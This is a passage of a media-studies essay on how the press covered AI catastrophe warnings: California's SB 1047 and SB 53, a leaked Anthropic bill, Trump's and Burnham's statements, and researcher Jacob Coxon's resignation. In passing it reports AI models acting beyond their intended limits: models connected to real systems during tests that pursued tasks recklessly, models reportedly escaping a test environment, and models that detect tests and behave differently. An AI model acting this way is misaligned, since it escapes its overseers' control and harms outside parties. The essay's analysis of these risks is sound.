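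The bill covers all of those dangers, but it also covers harm that no criminal directs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a "critical harm" partly as mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, caused by a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. This is the loss-of-control warning in legal language, and the closest either story comes to it is "automated crime." Someone who read only about hackers and bioweapons would have thought SB 1047 was about bad people getting hold of AI, and would not have learned that its author also worried about AI doing harm that nobody had told it to do.

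The omission is understandable, because editors can mention hackers without explaining the term. Official summaries were also vague. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for legislators, summed up the bill's aim as preventing "critical harms".

The claim that the bill required a "kill switch" spread widely. Reuters used the phrase, which is fair shorthand because developers did have to be able to shut their models down. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li went further in a Fortune column that August, warning that the switch would devastate open-source AI, in which developers publish a model for others to download and modify. She said programmers would fear that somebody might delete the model they had built on.

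The final text does not support that fear. It defines a full shutdown as stopping the training of a model and stopping the copies "controlled by a developer", which excludes copies on a stranger's computer. A better argument for Li's side was that the bill also made developers take reasonable care that modified versions of their models did not cause catastrophes, and a cautious company might have responded by not publishing its models at all. Reporters who repeated "kill switch" without the bill's definition of a shutdown gave readers no way to tell these two objections apart.

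Newsom's veto shifted the argument to one between him and Wiener, the two officials at the centre of the story, who agreed that the problem needed a remedy but disagreed about what it should be. Newsom's message agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill singled out the largest models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. Scientists who thought the whole danger imaginary had been prominent opponents of the bill, but Newsom did not give their argument as his reason for vetoing it.

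Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53. It requires large AI companies to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It requires less of companies than SB 1047 would have, but it describes the dangers more bluntly, listing a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the catastrophic risks.

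The two big news agencies described SB 53 differently. The Associated Press led with people using AI for catastrophes such as building a bioweapon or shutting down a banking system, again presenting the danger as human misuse. Reuters reported that companies would have to assess whether their technology could break free of human control or help make bioweapons. Reuters added only a few words to cover loss of control, which most stories about SB 1047 had left out.

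### Federal override and the leaked bill

Congress can override state laws like SB 53, which lawyers call preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban, but the idea returned in other forms. Reporters can cover preemption as a familiar dispute between Washington and the states, much as they would cover one over milk or car emissions.

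By the summer of 2026 the main safety bill in Congress was the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. On October 16 Politico published a confidential alternative that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Stanciuc (2026) described its contents for The Next Web in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Independent evaluators would check AI companies' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

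| Measure | How much harm counts | How the text describes loss of control | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Mass casualties or, for most kinds of harm, $500 million of damage | Conduct with limited human oversight that would be a crime if a person did it | The company had to be able to shut down its own copies; the state attorney general could sue |
| SB 53, signed 2025 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | Serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of the developer or user | Nobody under this law; the attorney general can seek fines |
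| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | The same as SB 53 | A model escaping its developer's control | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

The first headlines differed mainly in how much they emphasized the number of deaths. Bloomberg's story ran under a neutral headline, for example in the Deccan Chronicle, as *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mentioned the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries only in the article itself. Local radio sites ran the headline *Anthropic Proposes AI Safety Bill With Strict Death Threshold* (KFBK News Radio, 2026), with a summary that left out the injuries. That error matters because, under the draft, a model that threatened to seriously injure 60 people and kill none would meet the threshold.

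The figures of 50 people and $1 billion in Anthropic's draft were already in SB 53, a California law that many safety advocates supported. Calling them a "death threshold" makes it sound as if a company is deciding how many American deaths it can accept. SB 53 uses the figures to determine which risks a company has to plan for, and Anthropic's draft also uses them to determine when the government may intervene. A reporter who compared the two texts could have told readers that only the second use was new.

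Coverage then turned to Anthropic's reputation. Semafor's *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that a company "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" was on the defensive. This strategy frame is justified because Anthropic's influence in Washington depends partly on that reputation.

Stanciuc's article does much better than most campaign stories on the four reading questions. A leak and the reaction to it prompted the story. The article names specific dangers (a bioweapon, a cyberattack, a model escaping control) and two competing bills, and it quotes critics who give reasons. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, argued that evaluators without a licence would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Everyone in this dispute, including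 the company, accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe, so the dispute does not naturally include people who think neither bill is necessary.

The fullest comparison appeared in Transformer, a specialist publication on AI policy. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reported that under Anthropic's draft the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Calvin noticed that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. Hashim also complicated the criticism by reporting that the FRONTIER Act would override much the same state laws, and that Anthropic's draft improves on it in some places, including security and what to do when a model escapes containment. The article openly argues against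 the draft, but a reader could learn more about both bills from it than from the neutral headlines.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas in legislative language, and that the draft did not include everything it hoped to see in law. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI policy closely, quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and answers that a draft bill is normally what its author is asking for.

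This episode doesn't fit well with Politico's 2023 account, which described safety advocates and AI companies as one network seeking rules that suited it. Three years later, safety advocates made some of the loudest objections to an AI company's bill. Like Politico, though, Hashim attributed the proposed rules to self-interest, arguing that Anthropic had put its business ahead of its stated concerns.

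### A president and a prime minister

On September 29, 2026, President Trump announced that AI companies had signed an accord that would include internal and external reviews of the technology. Scripps News ran the Associated Press story under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On October 4, Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. He named it the Super Intelligence Force because he had been trying to rename AI "super intelligence".

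The agency's report on the task force, ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), explains the name, lists the members and says whom they will consult, but does not mention catastrophe or any other danger from AI. ABC's own short item, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), says the group will promote American dominance while "protecting American lives and interests", but not what it will protect them from. The task force's name uses a word that had been central to the extinction argument for a decade, yet neither story mentions that anyone fears superintelligence.

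The AP report also identifies one member, Scott Kupor, only by his government job. It doesn't mention a connection that would have interested campaign reporters. Kupor had been a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders were among the biggest donors to Leading the Future.

Less than two months after calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", Trump softened his tone and told *60 Minutes* that he did not mind guardrails. Reuters put this in its headline, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). The Chinese site Phoenix summarised the Reuters report in 凤凰网's *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026), whose headline adds that he was unwilling to fall behind China. Phoenix also reported that he had offered to work with Democrats, and that nobody knew what measures he had in mind. A headline about "openness" has little substance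 when the policy is this vague, but a president's change in attitude is newsworthy in itself.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went much further on November 30. He told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. The statement also announces a Cabinet committee on AI chaired by Burnham, but does not say whether the compact would be binding or what would happen to a country that broke it.

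Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The AP's report, published by ABC News as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), gave the letter's main conclusion but described the institute as "not certain" that AI could outrun human control, when the letter's phrase was "highly uncertain". Reuters quoted the stronger phrase in the version The Straits Times published as *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That version also included the institute's finding that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, which comes closer than anything else in either story to explaining why a government would worry.

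In the AP report, nobody outside government responds to Burnham. The response comes from Trump, who declared in a September post that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The post does not address whether an AI system could escape control. It was also out of date, since Trump had spoken favorably of guardrails three weeks before the report. The AP's own sentence is defensible because it refers to *international* guardrails, but the older quotation makes the two leaders look further apart than they were. The report does add a useful fact that neither leader gave, which is that the institute's American counterpart has about an eighth of the institute's budget.

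Both agencies reported the warning alongside a cyberattack that had crippled Britain's Department for Work and Pensions the week before, as did Barker (2026) in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* for The Week. Burnham had made the link himself, and it gave the story a real victim. But his office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, and nobody suggested that an AI system had acted on its own. As with SB 1047, a hacker was easier to picture than an AI system that nobody controls.

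### Why an official act changes the story

Metz's 2023 report on Hinton's fears attributed the opposing view to unnamed "other experts", while the AP's story about Burnham attributed it to the president of the United States. Barker's headline is about what a prime minister can do about the risks, not whether they exist. In Hallin's terms, official action puts the warning in the sphere of legitimate controversy, where reporters are expected to balance opposing views and a politician on each side is enough to do so. Hallin found something similar in reporting on Vietnam, where critics of the war got more coverage once political leaders were divided over it.

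In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist W. Lance Bennett based a prediction on this habit. His indexing hypothesis is that journalists adjust, or "index", the range of views in the news to the range they hear in mainstream government debate. He tested it on the *New York Times*' coverage of American aid to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. The newspaper carried more criticism of the aid when Congress resisted it and less when Congress gave in, although polls showed that most of the public opposed it throughout. The habit is sensible up to a point, since officials are available every day and can act on what they say.

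The hypothesis fits some of these stories. On October 4, 2026, the officials involved did not publicly disagree about the danger, and the reports included no disagreement about it, though extinction had been front-page news less than a month earlier. On November 30, two leaders disagreed, and the reports included their disagreement. After the SB 1047 veto, both officials accepted that catastrophe was worth preventing, and the argument moved to which models to regulate.

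Bordelon's 2023 Politico article is hard to explain if reporters simply follow officials. By that October, the White House had already obtained safety commitments from the leading AI companies, and Britain was about to host an international summit on AI safety. Yet Bordelon treated concern about catastrophe as something officials might have picked up from their advisers, rather than as a respectable position.

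Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is another poor fit, since it set off a wave of coverage without any official's help. Bennett and Steven Livingston had allowed for this in 2003, when they studied CNN's international news and found that unplanned events were driving more of it, but that officials still appeared in the stories. Officials entered the coverage of Coxon's warning within a week. On September 14, Trump was the subject of headlines such as Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

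The coverage of Anthropic's draft only partly fits the hypothesis. The critics Stanciuc quoted were lawyers and campaigners, which the hypothesis would not predict, but they compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress had introduced. Without that bill, they would have complained that the draft was too weak by their own standards, a story that an editor would be much less likely to accept.

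These are a handful of stories, and timing alone cannot show that officials changed the coverage. Politicians and reporters may both have been reacting to the same events, such as the year's cyberattacks. But if indexing is even partly right, attention to the warning will depend on politicians' interest as well as on the evidence. Coverage could dwindle after an election or a change of attitude in the White House, even if nothing has changed in the laboratories.

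Relying on officials is less of a problem when they have done some testing themselves. Unlike most of the people quoted in these stories, the AI Security Institute examines the models it writes about, and Burnham had it publish its letter on the day he spoke. A reporter who wanted to do more than contrast a prime minister with a president could have asked the institute which safety techniques had failed, and on which models.

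## What happened when extinction became front-page news in September 2026?

In September 2026 a resignation put the warning of extinction at the top of the news, with no bill, election or official report to prompt the coverage. For about a week reporters relayed, mostly accurately, what Jacob Coxon and some of his former colleagues at Anthropic believed. They did less to explain why the researchers believed it or what anyone could do about it. Critics accused reporters of telling the public that software had become conscious and was about to kill everyone. The stories examined here don't support that charge, although a few of their headlines and quotations help explain why critics made it.

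### The summer before

By September, reporters were already covering AI systems getting out of hand. Over the summer, several companies had disclosed that their models entered real outside systems during tests. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reminded readers of an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and of an attempt to trick real developers into approving malicious code.

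Anthropic described its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This account is less dramatic than TechSpot's phrase for the incidents, "going rogue", which suggests a rebellion. The behavior didn't require any intent to cause harm. Still, the incidents gave reporters a concrete, small-scale example of a system pursuing its goal past the limits its makers intended, which is what the extinction argument is about.

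People inside the companies had been speaking up too. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). The week Coxon resigned, OpenAI's head of research published a blog post about his concerns for humanity.

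### September 8 to September 14

Coxon gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted anything, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. On Tuesday, September 8, he announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself, and of "gambling with our lives". In his account, many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but thought they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

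Current Anthropic staff agreed with him the same night. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Another safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

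The post had 86 million views by Wednesday morning, Harding reported in the conservative Daily Wire (*Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*). That day, Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon on CNN, and a Wikipedia article about Coxon appeared. On public television, PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) gave the subject seven minutes, with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter as the guest. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, logged the resignation in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, although no AI system had done anything that day to prompt the entry. The entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), has a summary marked "AI generated".

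Lichtenberg reported that within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had described the risk as "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for colleagues. By Thursday afternoon, the post had passed 150 million views and the singer Sheryl Crow had urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

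On Monday, September 14, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. A hoax is a deliberate deception, so Trump was disputing the researchers' honesty, which is a separate question from whether they are right about AI. Reporters had spent the previous week collecting evidence of that honesty. Coxon had given up stock to speak out, and three current Anthropic employees had backed him under their own names. One of them, Hubinger, admitted that the company had no plan. Some observers suspected marketing, with Anthropic's stock-market listing weeks away. Still, readers could have judged Trump's accusation for themselves if a story had reported it alongside Hubinger's admission. They could not do so from a story about a clash between Trump and the technology industry.

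### Why this resignation?

Lichtenberg compared Coxon's post with earlier ones. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", his post drew roughly a million in 48 hours. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. X counts how often a post appears on screens, not how many people read it, and Lichtenberg's figures don't all cover the same period, but the gap is too large for these limitations to matter much.

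Coxon told WIRED that the attention was "basically a question of timing", after the summer's incidents. Better credentials don't explain it, because Leike had been more senior and Hinton was far better known. Lichtenberg stressed the anger about data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents had said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, so many people were ready to hear bad news about the companies behind them. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, also for Fortune, cited Hubinger's quick agreement as another reason.

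Timing alone probably doesn't explain why Coxon's post drew so much attention. The July letter had 1,100 signatories and came out amid the same backlash, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a test environment, yet it drew less. Perhaps this is because the signatories asked for "tools", while Coxon said "kill us all". It is also easier to put one 27-year-old who quit on television than 1,100 people who stayed in their jobs.

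Lichtenberg's other explanation, which isn't specific to AI, is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep running into it, which leads more of them to repeat it. He pointed out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Readers therefore can't tell from the size of the audience whether Coxon was more likely to be right than Sharma had been.

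### The same man in different outlets

Reporters had one thread, a few replies and a handful of interviews to work with, and produced noticeably different people from them.

In TheWrap, an entertainment-industry site, Welch's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) began with "several current and former Anthropic employees" and introduced Coxon as one of them, which makes the warning sound like a view held inside the company. CNN's *'Gambling with our lives'*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, treated him as the latest in a series. Its headline called him "Another AI employee", and the article noted that people who left OpenAI over safety had founded Anthropic. Fortune (2026) also called such resignations "not uncommon", but observed that Anthropic had largely avoided them until then.

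Other outlets portrayed Jacob Coxon as a prophet of doom. *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, a newsletter from the business publication The Information, covered the "shock waves" he had caused. Gizmodo's "Doomlord" was more openly a joke, and its writer suggested reading Coxon's most famous line by a campfire while holding a flashlight under one's chin. But the same article also explained his worry that competition between companies could lead to an AI nobody can control, and reported his objection to the word "doomer". He had told *Time* that the label was "kind of insane", given what the companies' own chief executives say in public.

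The summary of CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* (2026) quotes him saying that AI's development "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'". CBS did not distort Coxon, since the comparison was his own, but it chose the remark of his from which readers learn least about why an AI might be dangerous.

TMZ, a celebrity-news site, was calmer. Its *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) opens by assuring readers that they needn't worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet", and explains that Coxon feared how fast the systems were improving, not the systems already in use. This describes his position fairly, and more clearly than many reports did. The page is less clear about his motives. It labels one video "viral by accident", then reports that he had wanted his resignation to be useful by spreading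 on social media. He also gave a national newspaper an exclusive, which suggests that he hoped for an audience.

The *New York Times* presented Coxon to listeners as a whistleblower whose "rebellion" would "change everything", according to *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), a hostile account by a technology writer. On Fox News he came across as someone with a proposal for the president. Bode quotes him saying there that Trump could make "a good solid deal with China" and that he agreed with Trump that global-warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* led with Hubinger's estimate rather than with Coxon.

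Outlets on the left and right both emphasized the danger. The Daily Wire and the progressive site Common Dreams each put "kill us all" in their headlines, but they attributed it differently. The Daily Wire's headline says Coxon "claims" it, while Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* presents him as reporting what people inside the company fear, which is closer to what he wrote. Common Dreams also used the story politically, quoting the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, who observed that most "tech geeks" don't quit because their product could end humanity.

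Several outlets called Coxon a whistleblower, including the television host Megyn Kelly's site in *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026). The word usually means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing, and he had little to expose. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners". This important qualification to the charge that neither company was acting responsibly belonged near the top of more stories. His thread came closest to a disclosure when it said that executives tone down their private fears when they speak to the press.

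News outlets covered his finances in a similar way. Axios established that he left two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have become his to keep. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* focused on this sacrifice. Axios had also reported that he still held OpenAI stock, but Gizmodo left this out when it repeated that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation. Accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to raise the value of those shares, but readers weighing his motives should have had both facts.

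### Four months or three years

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023, where he worked on GPT-4o among other projects, then moved to Anthropic in 2026 and quit after four months. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, focused on the Anthropic job, introducing him as a 27-year-old with "all of four months" at the company. Ten days later, Bode added that this was barely long enough to learn the lunch menu. TechSpot introduced him as having spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model.

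Both descriptions are true, but the first makes him sound like a junior employee with a grievance and the second like a veteran. TechSpot wrongly reported that he moved to Anthropic in July 2026, which would mean he had been there two months, not four. PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an agency report, says he spent three years doing research "at both" companies, which could be misread as three years at each.

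Whether his four months at Anthropic or his three years in the industry matter more depends on the claim. His thread judged Anthropic's culture, and four months is thin experience for that. Three years of building these models is a decent basis for describing how they are made, how quickly they improve, and what researchers at two companies tell one another. Neither qualifies anyone to predict human extinction. A reporter with room for one sentence could have written "three years in the industry, the last four months of them at Anthropic", which is hardly longer than giving either figure alone.

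### What the researchers predicted

The stories also conflated several different forecasts. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) included most of them, along with a remark by Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board.

| Person | What might happen | By when | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | AI kills everyone | The end of the decade | None |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | Over 10% |
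| Samuel Marks | Extinction or a similarly bad outcome | Possibly the next few years | None |
| Paul Christiano | People permanently lose control of AI, and most could then die | No date; if they build superintelligence without better alignment | None |
| Dario Amodei, in 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |

"By the end of the decade" and "within the next decade" sound alike but end about six years apart. The Axios newsletter opened by reporting that three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", although Hubinger's timeframe ran to 2036. Reports also differed on what Hinton's well-known estimate of 10% to 20% referred to. Axios applied it to extinction, while Lichtenberg applied it to "AI-driven catastrophe", which could include a disaster that most people survive.

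Axios explained better than most why such numbers shock outsiders. Researchers can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing those odds for the next generation of aircraft. The comparison conveys how the number feels but not how uncertain it is, because Hubinger has no equivalent of the past crashes an engineer can count. Readers who distrust the figure for that reason still have to explain why the true risk would be comfortably lower.

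### What were readers supposed to do?

Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, wrote that a friend in her group chat of reporters had asked what she thought about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". She thought everyone should be asking this question and that Coxon had failed to answer it. He had not named a project that someone could shut down, released emails showing that leaders had ignored a danger, or proposed a law. She cited another technology journalist, Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

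The complaint is fair about the documents but too strong about remedies. Coxon had written that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which TechSpot and Fox Business reported. He had also asked researchers to consider whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without understanding its mind. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) opened with his appeal to other staff. On CNN, Cooper asked whether the companies' calls for regulation were lip service, and Coxon replied that they were "begging to be regulated". Although none of this amounts to a bill, a reporter could have asked a legislator, a chip maker or a sceptic whether a temporary ban would work.

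Forlini was in effect asking for a remedy and proof. Leaked emails could prove that a company had been careless, but they could not settle the main argument, which is about whether people will be able to control a system that does not exist yet. Better evidence would come from tests of current models and from how well the known methods of control hold up as models improve. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* came closer to giving readers something to examine. It noted that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. An inspector could look into that by asking, for instance, how often a company had delayed a release because of a test result.

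### Did the press say that software was conscious?

Bode made the most serious factual charge against the coverage. On September 14 he wrote that Coxon believed software could soon gain "full human-level awareness" and destroy humanity. On September 24 he broadened the charge, writing that the press had spent weeks falsely telling the public that software *had* gained such awareness and was poised to kill everybody on the planet.

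The stories described above did not report this. Axios wrote that "nobody is warning AI is an imminent high-level threat". TMZ's first sentence ends with "yet". TechSpot reported that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low but worried about what might follow once AI systems improve themselves. CNN quoted Coxon on future systems that could "hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources", which are abilities rather than feelings.

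The warning does not depend on AI being conscious. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without experiencing anything, and an AI system could likewise deceive its operators or copy itself to another computer. Bode made consciousness the central claim, which replaced the warning with one that is easier to dismiss.

He did not invent the association, though. In *Terminator*, which CBS quoted Coxon discussing, a military computer network becomes self-aware and decides to exterminate humanity. Coxon also told Axios that today's models "know when they're being tested" and "think about" it. Researchers mean that a model can detect signs of a test, mention them in its written reasoning and behave differently as a result. They can check this without deciding whether the model has an inner life. Axios printed the remark without that explanation, and some readers probably did picture a machine becoming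 self-aware.

The "about to" half of the charge has slightly more support. Headlines saying that AI could kill all humans rarely gave a date, and "by the end of the decade" was less than four and a half years away. Reporters almost always kept the word "could", but they often left out the condition it depended on, that companies would first have to build systems far more capable than the present ones. These couple of dozen stories can't rule out that a presenter somewhere told viewers AI had become conscious, but Bode was accusing the press in general.

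His other objections are better. He complained that Coxon and his colleagues had offered no evidence, and the Axios editors had partly conceded this, calling the warnings "vague" and "impossible to validate or appraise". He was also right that reporters seldom connected the story to weak regulators and the companies' political influence. His position is less dismissive than his headlines suggest. He accepts that people could use AI to develop new bioweapons or attack a power grid, and that automated hacking has entered a frightening new stage. Much of that is AI catastrophe risk, even if he doesn't call it that. But he rejects the idea that an AI might do such things without a person telling it to.

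### Critics and defenders

European writers made criticisms similar to Bode's. In the French media-criticism magazine *Arrêt sur images*, Thibault Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, called the episode a journalistic failure and a media panic that delighted the industry. The *Irish Times* ran two columns within four days. Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, linked apocalyptic talk to the sector's desire for investment. Hugh Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, thought the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Linehan's complaint best fits the stories themselves, which covered at length who was worried but gave readers little help in deciding whether they should worry too.

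WNYC's public-radio programme On the Media took a different line in *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, in which Brooke Gladstone interviewed Joshua Rothman of the *New Yorker* about two competing stories, one that plays up AI's power and one that plays it down. Both can lead people to misunderstand the technology and what to do about it. Bode's description of Coxon and his colleagues as "overpaid young gentlemen from IT" spooked by their own card tricks would be a good example of the second.

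Reporters can defend their coverage by arguing that what insiders believe is news, whether or not it is correct. If engineers at an aircraft company announced that they expected its next model to crash, a newspaper would report the warning before any crash happened. The Axios editors argued that members of Congress in particular needed to know what AI's creators thought, and that it seemed "reckless" to ignore people who see models before the public does. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport found the resignation less shocking than the replies from people who agreed and were staying. His title presents a forecast as a threat, but he was right to focus on the replies, which were the newest part of the story.

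This defence works for one of the two claims in Coxon's post. Colleagues can reliably report what people at Anthropic believe, and Hubinger, Marks and Benton all confirmed it at some risk to themselves. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, since close colleagues are unlikely to have reached their views independently. A story that reports "several insiders agree" without separating the two claims makes the second seem as well supported as the first. Even on the first claim, a few named researchers can't speak for all "the people building AI". The July letter had many more signatures, but it called for the means to slow down, and people could have signed it without thinking extinction likely.

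### How long it lasted

The numbers that circulated in September were view counts for a post on X, which do not measure how many articles editors ran or how much airtime broadcasters gave the subject. The dates of individual stories give a rough idea of how long the coverage lasted.

Coverage was heaviest between September 9 and September 14, and after that it depended on new events. On September 17 OpenAI disclosed six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, and PBS News responded by interviewing Coxon himself in *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026), eight days after the programme had discussed him with another reporter. By September 24 Bode was already writing about the tail end of the news cycle. On October 4 the news agencies covered Trump's Super Intelligence Force without mentioning extinction, but three days later Previty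 (2026), in *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'*, described for the gossip site RadarOnline how Coxon had stunned the comedian Jon Stewart.

Columnists were still arguing about it in December. Jennifer O'Connell (2026) complained in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner shouting* (*Irish Times*, December 6) that the people who issue these warnings never seem able to name a project or company that someone could shut down. Forlini had made the same objection two days after the post.

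## Is AI catastrophe covered like a fringe belief?

Large outlets mostly don't treat AI catastrophe as a fringe belief any more. In September 2026 they presented the warning as something senior insiders believed, with only a few jokes about prophets of doom. They still portray the belief as odd mainly in stories about street protesters and about a small group linked to several killings.

It is hard to say how reporters should treat warnings of AI catastrophe, because past cases support taking them either more seriously or less. Researchers faulted climate coverage for giving a small minority too much space. Astronomers complained that people laughed at asteroid warnings, and NASA is now building a $1.6 billion telescope to look for asteroids.

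### How news marks a belief as odd

Reporters seldom write that a view belongs in what Hallin called the sphere of deviance. They signal it, usually with one of five devices:

- ridicule, as in Gizmodo's "Doomlord" for Jacob Coxon
- scare quotes, as when a group has "research" or a "church"
- attention to appearance and group habits, such as robes, hats and shared houses
- psychological explanation, in which people believe something because they are lonely, anxious or under a leader's control
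- rebuttal by an outside authority, such as a professor or police officer, who gets the last word

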